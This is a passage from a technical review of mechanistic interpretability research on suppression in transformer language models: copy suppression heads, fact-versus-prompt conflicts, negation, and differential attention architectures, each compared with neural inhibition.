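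Neither percentage measures how much of the head's work on real text is copy suppression. For that, they deleted everything else the head does. They kept only the part of its output that lowered the logit of the attended token, and only for the 5% of context tokens that the model was predicting most strongly. They then measured how far the model's predictions moved from normal, using KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions:

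share of effect kept = 1 − (divergence with the restricted head) / (divergence with the head's output replaced by its average)

The result was 76.9%. Restricting only the output kept 81.1% of the effect, and restricting only the positions kept 95.2%.

The 76.9% figure is strong evidence about the head's main role, but the test is fairly lenient. Applied separately, the restrictions also kept more than half of the effect of many other late heads, although L10H7 scored highest when they were combined. Copy suppression accounted for 82% of the head's average effect on prediction error, but only 45% of the size of its effects on individual predictions, where gains and losses do not cancel out. The head made predictions worse almost as often as it made them better, though most heads in the last three layers were also harmful on more than a quarter of predictions.

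The account works best for the predictions that L10H7 improves most. McDougall and colleagues sampled from the 5% of predictions with the largest improvement, which provide half of the head's total benefit. In 80% of the sample, the suppressed token was among the model's ten leading predictions, among the two tokens the head attended to most, and among the ten tokens whose logits it lowered most.

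### What remains unexplained

McDougall and colleagues could not say exactly when or how strongly the head acts. When they recalculated its attention using only the directions for predicted tokens, they kept just 25% of its effect. Including related words and fitting two adjustment factors for each token raised this to 61%. So something else in the residual stream also guides the head's attention. In the name task, this extra signal, whose meaning is unknown, comes from the mover heads and matters slightly more than the direction for the predicted name.

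They also do not know why training produces such heads, though they offer three theories. One is that the heads reduce overconfidence. Raising the predicted word's probability from 98% to 99% lowers the training loss by only 0.01 if the prediction is correct. If it is wrong and the correct word has all the remaining probability, the same change raises the loss by 0.69. L10H7 does spread probability over more words and make the model less overconfident, while most heads do the opposite. But this could be a side effect rather than the reason training produces the head.

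Another theory is that early heads learn to copy words too freely and negative heads correct them. The third is that copy suppression arises because GPT-2 small uses the same matrix to read tokens and to score predictions, which tends to make the model predict the current token again. This cannot be the whole explanation, because McDougall and colleagues also found copy suppression, though weaker, in Pythia models, which use separate matrices.

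### Negative heads in other settings

When a sequence repeats, some heads in larger models reduce the likelihood of the token that came next the first time. McDougall and colleagues call these anti-induction heads, because induction heads do the reverse. They tested heads from several models for anti-induction on repeated random tokens and for copy suppression on the Mary and John sentences. Among heads with positive scores on both tests, those with stronger anti-induction also tended to have stronger copy suppression, and L10H7 ranked highest on both.

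Copy suppression offers a simple explanation for anti-induction. After a sequence such as A, B, A, induction heads predict B. Because B is now both predicted and present in the context, a copy suppression head lowers its score. Anti-induction may therefore be the same mechanism acting on a different kind of text, although the correlation alone doesn't prove this.

Whether copy suppression helps depends on what the earlier layers predict. In GPT-2 small, copy suppression heads lower "Mary", the correct name in the name task. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, found that these heads improve Pythia's performance on the same task. Pythia's earlier layers already predict both names strongly, and the heads lower the one that has appeared more often, "John", which is the wrong answer.

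Tigges and colleagues also found that Pythia's mover heads use the signal from the inhibition heads, but its copy suppression heads do not. The two kinds of suppression therefore differ, since inhibition heads change which name the mover heads select, while copy suppression heads respond to names that are already strongly predicted.

### How suppression develops in training

If negative heads exist to correct excessive copying, copying should appear in training no later than suppression. Tigges and colleagues found that in Pythia models, mover heads appeared after about 2 to 8 billion tokens of training and copy suppression heads appeared over a similar period, at varying speeds.

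In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin examine this stage more closely. For a period early in training, Pythia models prefer "John", the repeated name, to "Mary". At the low point, the 160-million-parameter model gave the correct name the higher logit in only 32% of prompts, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Its predictions of ordinary text were still improving. It rarely ranked either name first among all possible words, so the preference shows up only when the two names are compared.

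Dahiya and Blondin traced the preference to a set of heads that copy the repeated name. When they replaced these heads' outputs with averages from prompts without a repeated name, the balance shifted towards "Mary" in all three main models. They also changed the name that the heads read at the first "John", without changing the prompt or the second "John". The heads then supported the substituted name, so they were copying a particular name rather than just responding to repetition.

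Next, they found the head that contributed most to the correct preference at the end of training and traced it back through training. In the fully trained 160-million-parameter model, the head gives 93% of its attention to the second "John" and strongly lowers that name's logit. At the low point, it gave that position less than 1% of its attention and had almost no direct effect on the logit. A thousand training steps later, it gave that position 85%.

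To test whether this head's development could explain the recovery, Dahiya and Blondin copied its mature weights into the early model and changed nothing else. The table shows the percentage of prompts in which "Mary" had the higher logit, and what share of the gap in logit difference between the early and mature models the copied weights closed.

| Model size | Accuracy at the low point | Accuracy after the transplant | Gap closed |
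|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 32% | 69% | 35.3% |
| 410 million | 29% | 89% | 67.9% |
| 1 billion | 36% | 81% | 40.5% |

Copying the mature weights of eight randomly chosen heads closed at most 11% of the gap in any model. Multiplying the early head's output by 16 left the 160- and 410-million-parameter models below chance, so training had to change what the head computed, not just strengthen its output. The rest of the recovery involves other heads. In the 410-million-parameter model, adding the mature weights of eight heads that promote the correct name raised the share from 67.9% to 88.1%.

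A similar order appeared in two GPT-2 models that another group had trained independently, though a different head became the main suppressor in each. Dahiya and Blondin do not know why copying comes first. Suppression may be useful only once there is something to suppress, or the order may come from the training data. They also trained small models on a simplified task with sequences of three symbols. The answer was usually the last symbol, but in the rare sequences where the last symbol repeated the first, it was the middle one. In all ten runs, accuracy on these rare sequences fell below chance at some point. A common copying rule with rare exceptions is therefore enough to produce a temporary dip in accuracy, but this does not explain the order in real language models.

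These results fit the theory that suppression corrects excessive copying. They are weaker evidence for copy suppression itself, because Dahiya and Blondin selected their head for lowering the repeated name's score, not for responding to the model's current prediction. Removing early information about the repetition reduced the head's attention to the second "John" from 93% to 68% in the smallest model. The head could be responding to the repetition, to the prediction of "John", or to both. A better test would be to strengthen the prediction of "Mary" before this head and check whether it suppresses "Mary" instead.

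### Suppressing the leader or its rivals

In biased competition, the favoured candidate suppresses its rivals, so a small advantage can grow. Copy suppression instead provides negative feedback by lowering the leading word's score, which shrinks its lead and sometimes reverses it.

Two of McDougall and colleagues' experiments indicate that the negative heads attend to whichever candidate is leading, rather than to a particular word, and attend to it more when its prediction is stronger. In the name task, the two negative heads, L10H7 and L11H10, normally attend more to "Mary" than to the first "John". When the researchers replaced the mover heads' signal with one from a sentence about other people, both heads attended almost equally to the two names. When they instead added more of the "Mary" prediction to the negative heads' queries, the heads attended more to "Mary".

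One of the two negative heads also partly regulates the other. When L10H7 lowers a word, that word is a weaker prediction by the time it reaches L11H10, which then suppresses it less. Ablating L10H7 makes L11H10 suppress the word more, which is one reason the model can repair itself after damage. L11H10 can respond to L10H7, but L10H7 can't respond to L11H10, so this is not a full feedback loop.

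With copy suppression, a rival may even raise a word's logit instead of lowering it. Suppose a negative head can attend either to a predicted word or to the first token in the text, where it has no effect. If the word's attention score is higher by 1, it gets 73% of the attention. If a second, equally strongly predicted word also appears in the text, each word gets 42%. If full attention would subtract 2 from a logit, the first word loses about 1.5 without the rival in the text and 0.8 with it, so its logit is higher when the rival is present.

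The example is simplified, since real heads also respond to signals other than the predicted word, but it suggests an easy experiment. Researchers could compare prompts in which the model expects one word from the context with prompts in which it expects two, keeping the initial prediction of the first word equally strong. If copy suppression works as in the example, L10H7 should subtract less from the first word when the model also expects the second, whereas mutual suppression predicts that it should subtract more.

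Copy suppression also lacks a separate bias signal, because the suppression depends largely on how strongly the model already predicts the candidate. It comes closer to meeting the fifth criterion, since the signal for "love" at the final position is strong in the earlier layers and weaker after L10H7. However, the vector at the earlier "love" remains intact, and the signal fades because "love" was the leading candidate, not because it had lost.

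### Repetition suppression and gain control

In some respects, repetition suppression is a better biological comparison for copy suppression than biased competition is. In repetition suppression, inferior temporal neurons respond more weakly to a repeated picture. Both effects depend on an earlier appearance of the item and don't require a competing item. They also persist despite small changes to the repeated item, such as a picture's size or a word's ending.

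But L10H7 acts only when a word has appeared earlier and the model is already predicting it next, often because of those earlier mentions. In the monkey experiments, the response falls when the picture appears again, whereas the head in GPT-2 small lowers the prediction of a word that has not yet appeared a second time. The word may never appear again, as with "love" in the proverb.

Repetition in language models also has effects that simple neural fatigue would not predict. Wang (2026), in *When More Becomes Less*, put up to 30 copies of a word in a prompt and measured the model's probability for that word in two places. Immediately after the copies, the probability rose with their number and then levelled off. In a new sentence after the copies, it typically rose and then fell. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, for example, it averaged 22% after three copies and 6.5% after 30.

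The typical word's probability fell from its peak in all 13 models tested. If each copy simply weakened the word's representation, the probability should have fallen in both places where the models made predictions. The paper shows that the effect of repetition depends on where the model makes its prediction, which makes a general comparison with repetition suppression harder to defend. It does not claim that the models have anything like human fatigue, nor does it trace the decline to copy suppression heads.

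Comparing L10H7 to gain control captures its negative feedback, which the comparison to repetition suppression misses. In neuroscience, gain control means adjusting how strongly neurons respond to their input, often according to the activity around them. Divisive normalization is one form. L10H7 similarly acts more strongly on stronger predictions, and keeps the model from becoming too confident.

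L10H7 is too selective to be a simple gain control, which would scale all the candidates together. Halving every logit in the proverb example would reduce "love" and "war" from 5 and 4 to 2.5 and 2. "Love" would still be ahead, with a probability of 62% instead of 73%. L10H7 subtracts from "love" and leaves "war" alone, which can change their order. It also does little when the model is overconfident about a word that is not in the text.

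Copy suppression resembles repetition suppression in what makes a word eligible for suppression, and gain control in how the amount of suppression varies. Neither resemblance is close enough to treat copy suppression as the same mechanism. The closest description is a selective correction for copying.

### When lowering the leader changes the winner

A defender of the parallel could reply that the outcome is what matters. If "love" leads and the head lowers its score far enough, "war" overtakes it. Biased competition can also overturn an early leader, as when neurons that respond to a distractor stop responding during visual search. On this view, copy suppression is a case in which the distractor leads at first.

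The comparison fails when the leading candidate is the right answer. If the monkey is looking for the picture that the neuron prefers, the neuron's response to that picture stays high because the attentional template supports it. L10H7 has no equivalent support for a correct candidate. In the name task, the head lowers "Mary" even though it is both the leading candidate and the right answer. McDougall and colleagues note that the reduction is too small to change the top prediction, so here the head only affects the model's confidence.

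Copy suppression can influence which token is selected, but so can many other mechanisms, including a random change to the logits, so a change of winner is weak evidence of competition. Biased competition also predicts that strengthening the target should weaken its rivals, whereas strengthening "Mary" makes head L10H7 suppress "Mary" itself more.

Negation is a better example of context overturning the leading candidate. A model asked "What is not the capital of Spain?" has to reject "Madrid", its answer to the ordinary question. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, tested eight models on pairs of questions like this. When the models had answered the ordinary question correctly, they gave the same answer to the negated one in 37–71% of cases. Claude Sonnet 5 did so about 40% of the time and GPT-5.6 Luna 52%.

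In four of the open models, Yoon and colleagues found a direction in the residual stream that carries the negation. When they removed it from Gemma 3-12B at the final position, the original answer returned in up to 48.6% of the cases where negation had changed it. When the negation is present, heads that retrieve "Madrid" attend less to "Spain", other heads attend more to the words that specify a capital, and some neurons promote an alternative such as "Paris". This direction is much closer to a separate bias signal than anything in copy suppression, because it comes from the instruction rather than from the strength of "Madrid".

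The mechanism still falls short of mutual suppression, because the negation signal weakens "Madrid" and strengthens "Paris" through different components, and the experiments do not show either answer suppressing the other. The models also failed more often when they were more confident in the original answer, which suggests that the suppression did not increase enough to offset a stronger leading answer. Yoon and colleagues reduced these failures by training a model to shift its preferences further when its original answer was more confident. Negation then shares one useful feature with copy suppression, a correction that grows with the strength of the leading answer, but the instruction still determines whether the model applies it.

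## Conflicts between stored facts and the prompt

In the negation experiments, the question ruled out an answer that the model had stored during training. A prompt can also supply a competing answer by stating something that contradicts a stored fact. One answer then comes from the model's weights and the other from the prompt. This setup suits a test of biased competition because a researcher can in principle present either answer without the other.

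### Apple against Google

Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, gave GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can copy "Google" from the first sentence or recall "Apple". There were 10,000 prompts for each model, built from a dataset that pairs facts with plausible falsehoods. GPT-2 preferred the prompt's answer in 96% of them. (One sentence of the paper reverses this by mistake.)

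Ortu and colleagues followed the two answers through the network by applying the model's final matrix to the residual stream after each layer, which gives every word a provisional logit. In GPT-2's early layers, "Apple" had its highest logit at the word "iPhone", and "Google" had its highest at its own position. In later layers, both had their highest logits at the final position, where the model makes its prediction. At that position, the lead of "Google" over "Apple" appeared after the fifth layer and then grew, and attention heads contributed more to it than feedforward blocks did.

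Several heads in the later layers copied "Google". L10H7, the copy suppression head, and L11H10 counteracted this, as they do when they lower "Mary" in the name task. They supplied 33% and 37% of the network's total contribution against the prompt's answer. Each attended to "Google" and lowered its logit by about 1.1, rather than raising "Apple".

At their normal strength, these heads rarely change the answer. Ablating both reduced the share of true answers from 4.1% to 0.65%. But when Ortu and colleagues multiplied the two heads' attention to "Google" by five, the share rose from 4% to about 50%. In Pythia, the same change to three heads raised it from 30% to about 50%. They multiplied the attention after the softmax, so attention to every other position stayed the same. "Apple" overtook "Google" because the heads subtracted more from the score for "Google", not because they added support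 for "Apple".

### Suppressing copies, true or false

These results could mean that the heads detect and suppress false answers, or that they suppress anything the model is about to copy. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) distinguished between the two explanations by putting the true answer in the prompt, as in "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Apple. iPhone was developed by". Heads that suppress only false answers should not suppress "Apple" here.

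Strengthening the heads made true answers less common. GPT-2 gave the true answer in less than 90% of prompts when the attention was multiplied by five, and in less than 70% when it was multiplied by ten. Pythia also fell below 70% at ten, and its other answers were mostly "the" or "also". General damage to the network probably doesn't explain this, because strengthening random heads in the same layers of GPT-2 had little effect on the original prompts at multipliers up to ten.

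The heads therefore suppress copied tokens rather than false ones, as the copy suppression account predicts. The text and the stored fact agree in these prompts, so "Apple" has no obvious competitor, yet the heads still suppress it.

Campregher and colleagues also found that much of the apparent recall was copying. In 62% of the GPT-2 prompts, the subject contained the answer, as "Microsoft Office 2007" contains "Microsoft". With a multiplier of ten, GPT-2 gave the true answer in 71% of these prompts but only 23% of the others. In 45% of the others, it gave neither the true nor the false answer. Making the false answer less likely often led the model to copy a different word or produce something unrelated. Pythia recalled more than GPT-2, and strengthening its heads still raised the share of true answers from about 30% to about 40% when the subject didn't contain the answer.

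### Other prompts and other models

In a second replication, *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) found a flaw in the original data. Each model was supposed to complete every sentence correctly when the prompt contained no false claim. Of 10,000 sentences each, Pythia completed 9,137 correctly and GPT-2 only 5,179. The main results held when they selected new prompts. GPT-2 still copied the false answer in 95% of 6,098 cases, and strengthening the same two heads still helped.

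The size of the effect depended heavily on the wording. The table shows the share of true answers among prompts where GPT-2 gave either the true answer or the false one stated in the prompt. "Strengthened" means that the attention of L10H7 and L11H10 to the false answer was five times its normal value.

| Opening word and format | Normal | Strengthened |
|---|---|---|
| "Redefine", repeated sentence | 5% | 46% |
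| "Review", repeated sentence | 2% | 31% |
| "Fact Check", repeated sentence | 3% | 32% |
| "Verify", repeated sentence | 4% | 43% |
| "Validate", repeated sentence | 6% | 50% |
| "Assess", repeated sentence | 6% | 49% |
| "Redefine", followed by a question | 50% | 94% |

In the last row, a question such as "What company developed iPhone?" replaces the second sentence. This change alone helped the true answer about as much as strengthening the heads did, so much of Google's advantage in the original experiment must come from repeating the sentence, which makes the model more likely to finish it the same way. The 94% is less impressive than it looks because, with the heads strengthened, the model gave neither answer to more than 1,300 of the 4,329 questions.

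The results also depended on the subject of the prompt. Over half of the original GPT-2 prompts were about vehicles or computers, where product names often contain the company's name. When the heads were strengthened, true answers outnumbered false ones only in those two categories and in internet and telecoms. Campregher and colleagues found even more specialised heads in Pythia. One favours the prompt's answer when the answer is a place and the stored answer when it is a language, so its average effect across all prompts is close to zero.

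Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model, has no comparably concentrated group of opposing heads. Dotsinski and colleagues switched off the head that contributed most to copying and, separately, strengthened the two that opposed it most. Both changes were only mildly effective, with true answers rising from 15% to 22%. About half the size of each answer's logit also came from the last layer. Either copying and the opposition to it are spread over more heads in this model, or reading provisional logits misses the important heads.

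Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, tested 31 models with prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". Larger models generally relied more on stored answers, though model families differed considerably. The paper also tested recall without the false statement. GPT-2 and the Pythia models up to 2.8 billion parameters recalled none of the book authors, so when these models copy a false author from the prompt, there is probably no stored answer competing with it. Capitals are a fairer test of competition, because models with at least 1.4 billion parameters recalled 85% or more of them.

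Fouilhé and colleagues also report that Li and colleagues (2025) found that heads favouring the prompt and heads favouring memory can switch roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly. A head's role in one kind of prompt may therefore be a poor guide to its role in another.

### Does the instruction bias the outcome?

In biased competition, changing the task should change which candidate wins. Campregher and colleagues replaced the opening "Redefine" with others, including "Repeat", "New fact" and "Pretend the following is true". Each important head in GPT-2 kept supporting the same answer, and only the strength of its support varied somewhat. This suggests that the instruction does not determine which answer these heads support.

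The test is weak, though, because none of these openings is an instruction to reject the claim. "Fact Check" and "Verify" come closer, but Dotsinski and colleagues found that they produced slightly fewer true answers than "Redefine" did. GPT-2 was not trained to follow instructions, so it may have treated these words as ordinary text. Dotsinski and colleagues point out that "Fact Check" often begins the titles of articles that present evidence for a claim.

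Wording also matters in newer models. In Qwen3-14B, the share of stored answers changed by 95 percentage points between the question format and a sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of". Neither format specifies which source to trust, so the change is hard to attribute to anything like an attentional template. *Task Matters* (2025) varied the task while keeping the knowledge constant. Conflicts had little effect on tasks that required little knowledge but substantially impaired performance on tasks that required a lot. Neither this result nor the Qwen3-14B result identifies a component that carries the bias.

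### A default that familiar names switch off

Anthropic's researchers found a different kind of inhibition in Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. When a user asks a question, a group of "can't answer" features seems to be active by default and makes the model more likely to decline. If the question is about Michael Jordan's sport, features for known entities and known answers inhibit this group, and the model answers "Basketball". Without that inhibition, as with an unfamiliar name such as Michael Batkin, the model declines to answer.

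The researchers tested this by changing the features directly. Activating the "known answer" features in the Batkin prompt suppressed the "can't answer" features, and the model named a seemingly random sport. Weakening them in the Jordan prompt sometimes made the model sound uncertain. The same circuit helps explain some of the model's errors. When a user asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the name was familiar enough to weaken the default, and the model named a famous paper that Karpathy did not write.

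This is a clear example of one group of features lowering the activity of another, which resembles inhibition between neurons more closely than subtracting from a logit does. But the evidence shows inhibition in only one direction. Activating the "unknown name" features in the Jordan prompt was not enough to make the model decline, and the researchers did not report that the "can't answer" features suppress the known-entity ones. The researchers also had to change the features by much more than their normal activity, so the circuit is probably only part of the explanation.

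### Is the suppression mutual?

Ortu and colleagues found that the logits of both answers rose steadily through GPT-2's layers, from below 1 to around 15. In visual search, the signal for a distractor appears briefly and then fades, but the losing answer's logit at the final position keeps rising. The two answers could still be suppressing each other. "Apple" might have reached 17 if the prompt hadn't mentioned Google, and "Google" might have gone higher if the model had never learned who made the iPhone. Because they compared the two answers within the same prompt, they couldn't tell whether either was weaker than it would have been alone.

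Zhang and Lin (2026), in *Simulated Adoption*, came closest to making this comparison. They took 300 questions from two standard knowledge tests and added statements that presented a wrong answer as true or preferred. They measured the correct answer's logit with and without these statements in Qwen-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and GLM-4-9B. The statements lowered the logit sharply, mostly in the last fifth of the layers, and often brought it to zero or below.

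That is evidence for one half of mutual suppression, but the study's design weakens it. Zhang and Lin kept only the cases in which the model switched to the wrong answer, so they selected for a fall in the correct one. They do not describe a control with the same amount of unrelated text. The questions in these tests also normally come with answer options, so the wrong answer may have been present in the neutral version too. They did not measure the other half, whether the stored answer weakened the wrong one.

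Their analysis does include a way for two answers to suppress each other without an inhibitory component. The model rescales the residual stream to a standard length before applying the final matrix. Suppose the vector has a length of 3 along the direction for "Apple", and the prompt adds 4 along a perpendicular direction for "Google", making the total length 5. Rescaling the total to 1 reduces Apple's part to 0.6 and Google's to 0.8, whereas either alone would have been 1. This is a form of divisive normalization, and it would meet the first criterion by arithmetic, much as softmax does.

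The effect seems too small to matter much. Zhang and Lin found that the vector grew by about 2% in Llama but shrank slightly in the other two models, and the correct answer still collapsed.

Zhang and Lin conclude that the prompt bypasses the stored answer without erasing it, because the change it makes to the residual stream is almost perpendicular to the direction for the correct answer. The average cosine similarity was between −0.06 and −0.15. However, the prompt could still suppress the answer directly, since a change of length 100 with a cosine of −0.1 subtracts 10 along that direction. In Qwen and GLM, the cosine accounted for about 90% of the variation in how far the logit fell, so the small negative part of the change may be what lowers the logit.

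#### Switching off recall

Other evidence suggests that the prompt can weaken a stored answer before that answer reaches the final position. Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026), in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, gave models that accept both text and images false statements such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in Tokyo". When a model processes a familiar name, feedforward blocks at the name's position normally add stored facts about it, and later heads retrieve the relevant one.

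When Paraselli and colleagues stopped the name in the question from attending to the false statement, the models shifted strongly towards the stored answer. They then repeated the experiment but forced the feedforward blocks at the name to produce the same output as in a normal run, and most of the shift disappeared. The false statement must therefore have acted mainly by reducing how much those blocks promoted the stored answer.

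When a picture replaced the name in the question, the models took more layers to identify what the picture showed, and the suppression came too late. Gemma-3-12B gave the stored country for a building in 2% of cases when the question named the building and in 83% when it showed a picture. Inserting the picture's late-layer representation at the first layer reduced stored answers towards the level for text. The inhibition heads in GPT-2 medium may have a similar timing problem.

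This is better evidence for the fifth criterion than anything in the Mary and John circuit, where the vectors for "John" stay intact. Here the stored answer has less support at the position where the model would normally retrieve it. But a feedforward block can contribute less because its input has changed, without anything inhibiting it, just as a V4 neuron can fire less because V2 sends it fewer spikes. Paraselli and colleagues tested only whether the prompt suppresses memory. Their main measure was also the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities, which does not distinguish a weaker stored answer from a stronger answer from the prompt.

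The reverse effect is possible in principle. In the iPhone prompt, the first "iPhone" comes before "Google", and GPT-2 already begins to recall "Apple" there. A head at "Google" could read this and weaken the false claim before the model reaches the second sentence. None of these experiments looked for such a head.

#### Answers that lead and then lose

Two other papers describe cases where the higher-ranked answer changes within a single forward pass. *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes* (2025) compared questions that have a tempting wrong answer with questions that don't. When a question about capitals had a tempting wrong answer, OLMo-2 13B ranked it above the correct answer in the middle layers and below it in later layers. Without a tempting wrong answer, the model ranked the correct answer higher throughout. Larger models showed less of this interference.

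In the other paper, *CoRect* (2026), the suppressed answer is the correct one. It often had a high probability in the middle layers, but the model didn't output it. The model lost the correct answer in the later layers in 154 cases, and only at the last layer in another 128. The paper calls this "parametric suppression".

Both patterns look like the time course in visual search, but the measurements are relative. The first paper tracks the difference between two answers, and a word's rank or probability can fall because other words' logits have risen. An answer could lose its lead while its own logit keeps rising, as "Apple" does in GPT-2.

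#### Facts that interact without suppression

Two facts in the same prompt can also affect each other's representation without either being suppressed. Shu (2026), in *Shared relations, specific choices*, gave three small models pairs of facts such as "Lina is red" and "Niko is blue", then asked about one person. Shu varied the two colours independently to separate the part of the internal state that depends on each colour from the part that depends on their combination, which in this design is whether they match.

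At the middle layers, the combination of colours accounted for 49% of the colour-related variation in GPT-2, 82% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 65% in Llama-3.2-1B. Most of the variation due to the combination was the same whichever person the question was about. In a version with both colours and shapes, the models also kept the relation between the colours when the question was about shape. The models therefore retain information about facts they don't need for the question, which is hard to reconcile with strong suppression of the losing candidate. Mutual suppression would also make the variation depend on the combination, but so would a simple record of whether the colours match.

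Correlations are even less specific. *Feature Rivalry in Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) uses "rivalry" to mean a strong negative correlation between features, so that one tends to be active when the other is not. Rivalry was significantly stronger for ambiguous questions at two of the 13 layers tested, with the larger difference at the first layer. The network has done almost no processing by then, so the correlations may mostly reflect which words appear in which questions. Rivalry also weakened towards the final layer, whereas competition that builds up over the layers should strengthen it.

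### Measuring each answer with and without its rival

Reynolds and colleagues could identify mutual suppression because they recorded the response to each bar alone as well as to the pair. A comparable experiment in a transformer needs four kinds of prompt.

| Subject | Prompt states that Google developed it | Prompt has a neutral sentence instead |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone | Both answers present | "Apple" alone |
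| An invented product | "Google" alone | Neither answer present |

The researcher would measure the signal for each answer at every layer. One suitable measure is the answer's provisional logit minus the average for several companies that the prompt does not mention, which removes any shift that affects all companies equally. The calculation then resembles the sensory interaction index in the monkey experiments:

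- Effect on "Apple" = signal with both present − signal for "Apple" alone
- Effect on "Google" = signal with both present − signal for "Google" alone

Suppression is mutual only if each answer's signal is weaker when the other answer is present. Suppose Apple's signal falls from 8 to 6 when the prompt mentions Google, and Google's signal is 10 for the invented product but 9 for the iPhone, which the model associates with Apple. Each answer then weakens the other. If Google's signal is 10 in both cases, the prompt's answer suppresses the stored one, but not the reverse. A copy suppression head that subtracts the same amount from "Google" in both prompts would not change the difference between Google's two signals.

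The neutral sentence must be chosen carefully because adding any text can change what a model recalls. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites an experiment by Cheng and colleagues (2024) in which six models failed to use a stored answer in over 60% of cases when the prompt began with a passage, even an irrelevant one. Comparing the iPhone question alone with the same question plus a false claim would therefore exaggerate the effect of the rival answer.

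*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) is a better comparison for statements that compete within a prompt. At a fixed length of 2,048 tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B's loss on the correct answer rose from 0.03 with no conflicting statement to 1.37 with one and 3.45 with six or more. Neutral text of the same length did little harm. The loss also varied with how much attention the correct statement received, so the ordinary sharing of attention under softmax could explain much of the result.

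The same filler can also have opposite effects on different models. When Fouilhé and colleagues put 128 tokens about plant cells between the false statement and the question, Pythia-2.8B's use of the false answer rose from 29% to 93%. The same text reduced it by up to 39 percentage points in some Ministral models. An experiment would need several fillers, and the effect of the rival would have to hold with all of them.

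If both effects were negative, the researcher could next vary the strength of each candidate answer. Fouilhé and colleagues found that in 17 of the 31 models, stored answers won more often for countries that people write about frequently. Under mutual suppression, a better-known fact should further lower the signal for the false answer, and a more emphatic false statement should further lower the signal for the stored answer. The researcher could also tell an instruction-trained model to answer from the passage or from general knowledge. If the third criterion holds, this instruction will change each answer's signal much more when both answers are present than when one is alone.

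The hardest condition to create is "Google" alone, with no competing answer. If the subject has an invented name, the model may guess a developer from how the name sounds, and that guess would be an unintended competitor to "Google". Real subjects that the model cannot answer questions about have a similar problem, because a stored fact can be too weak to appear in the output and still influence earlier layers.

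## Models built with explicit inhibition

Researchers can build suppression into a model instead of looking for it in a trained one, then train the new model alongside an ordinary one and compare the two. If the new model predicts text better, the added part was useful for that architecture, data and training method. But the addition usually also changes other things, such as the number of parameters, the size of a layer's output and how easily the model trains. To credit inhibition with the gain, researchers need control models with those other changes but no inhibition.

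### Attention with negative weights

Softmax weights are never negative, so they let a head ignore a position but not subtract its content. *Differential Transformer* (2024) removes this restriction by giving each head two sets of queries and keys, which share one set of values. The head computes two softmax maps and subtracts one from the other:

weights = softmax(first scores) − λ × softmax(second scores)

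The model learns λ during training. Suppose the first map gives three positions weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the second gives them 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, and λ is 0.8. Subtracting λ times the second map from the first gives final weights of 0.42, −0.18 and −0.04, which sum to 1 − λ. A negative weight means that the head adds the opposite of what it would normally copy from that position, so content that would have raised a word's logit lowers it instead.

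*Differential Transformer* explains the benefit by analogy with noise-cancelling headphones. Ordinary heads often spread much of their attention thinly over irrelevant text. Suppose the first map gives 0.3 to the position with the answer and 0.01 to each of 70 irrelevant positions, while the second gives 0.02 to the answer and 0.014 to each irrelevant position. With λ at 0.7, subtracting the second map almost cancels the irrelevant weights and raises the answer's share of the total from 30% to about 95%. In one test, models had to retrieve two of six facts scattered through 4,000 tokens of text. The differential model was right 85% of the time and the ordinary one 55%.

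Kong, Jang and Kwak (2025), in *Understanding Differential Transformer Unchains Pretrained Self-Attentions*, found only partial support for this explanation. They trained a differential model, and its two maps did overlap most on unimportant tokens. But the final weights were not concentrated on a few positions. Except in the lowest layers, fewer of them were close to zero than in an ordinary transformer, and many were negative. They therefore attribute part of the benefit to greater expressive range, because a head can give content a negative weight as well as a weight near zero. They also found that the heads duplicated one another less and that the model trained more smoothly, though training was much less smooth when they kept λ fixed.

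In *Differential Transformer V2*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) revise the design and suggest another reason subtraction helps. Softmax weights must sum to one, which makes it hard for a head to add nothing. Subtracting two similar attention maps lets the head's output shrink almost to zero, which they consider important for stable training. This is useful, but reducing a head's whole output isn't the same as suppressing one candidate in favour of another.

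The benefit of differential attention is also uncertain. Ye and colleagues reported a loss 0.02 to 0.03 lower than an ordinary transformer's after a trillion tokens, in runs that were still under way. But Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, found no benefit when they trained 1.2-billion-parameter models with the same data and settings. Differential attention averaged 47.8% on 12 tasks and the standard model 48.3%, but the difference was not significant after correction for the number of designs tested. They did not tune the settings for each design, and their models read only 1,024 tokens at a time, so they may have missed an advantage on long texts. The best design, Softpick, scored 49.2%. It subtracts the average weight from every softmax weight and sets negative results to zero, which suppresses weakly matching positions without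 negative weights.

### Opposing one sense of a word

A type of language model called a Backpack allows a cleaner test. For each token in its vocabulary, it has several sense vectors, which it learns in training and which stay the same in every context. An underlying transformer processes the text and computes a weight for each sense of each token so far. The model then adds up the weighted sense vectors to make its prediction:

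output = Σ (weight of the sense in this context) × (fixed sense vector)

Because this is a plain sum, researchers can calculate exactly how much each sense contributes to the logit of any word.

In the original Backpack, the sense weights come from softmax, so a financial context can select the finance sense of "bank" or ignore the river sense, but it cannot give the river sense a negative weight. Skianis, Meladianos and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Backpack Language Models*, replaced each softmax map with the difference of two maps and let the model learn a separate λ for each sense. The table shows the weights on two senses of "bank" in a sentence about a river and one about finance.

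| Model | Sense | River context | Financial context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax Backpack | Finance | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| Softmax Backpack | River | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Differential Backpack | Finance | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| Differential Backpack | River | −0.10 | −0.50 |

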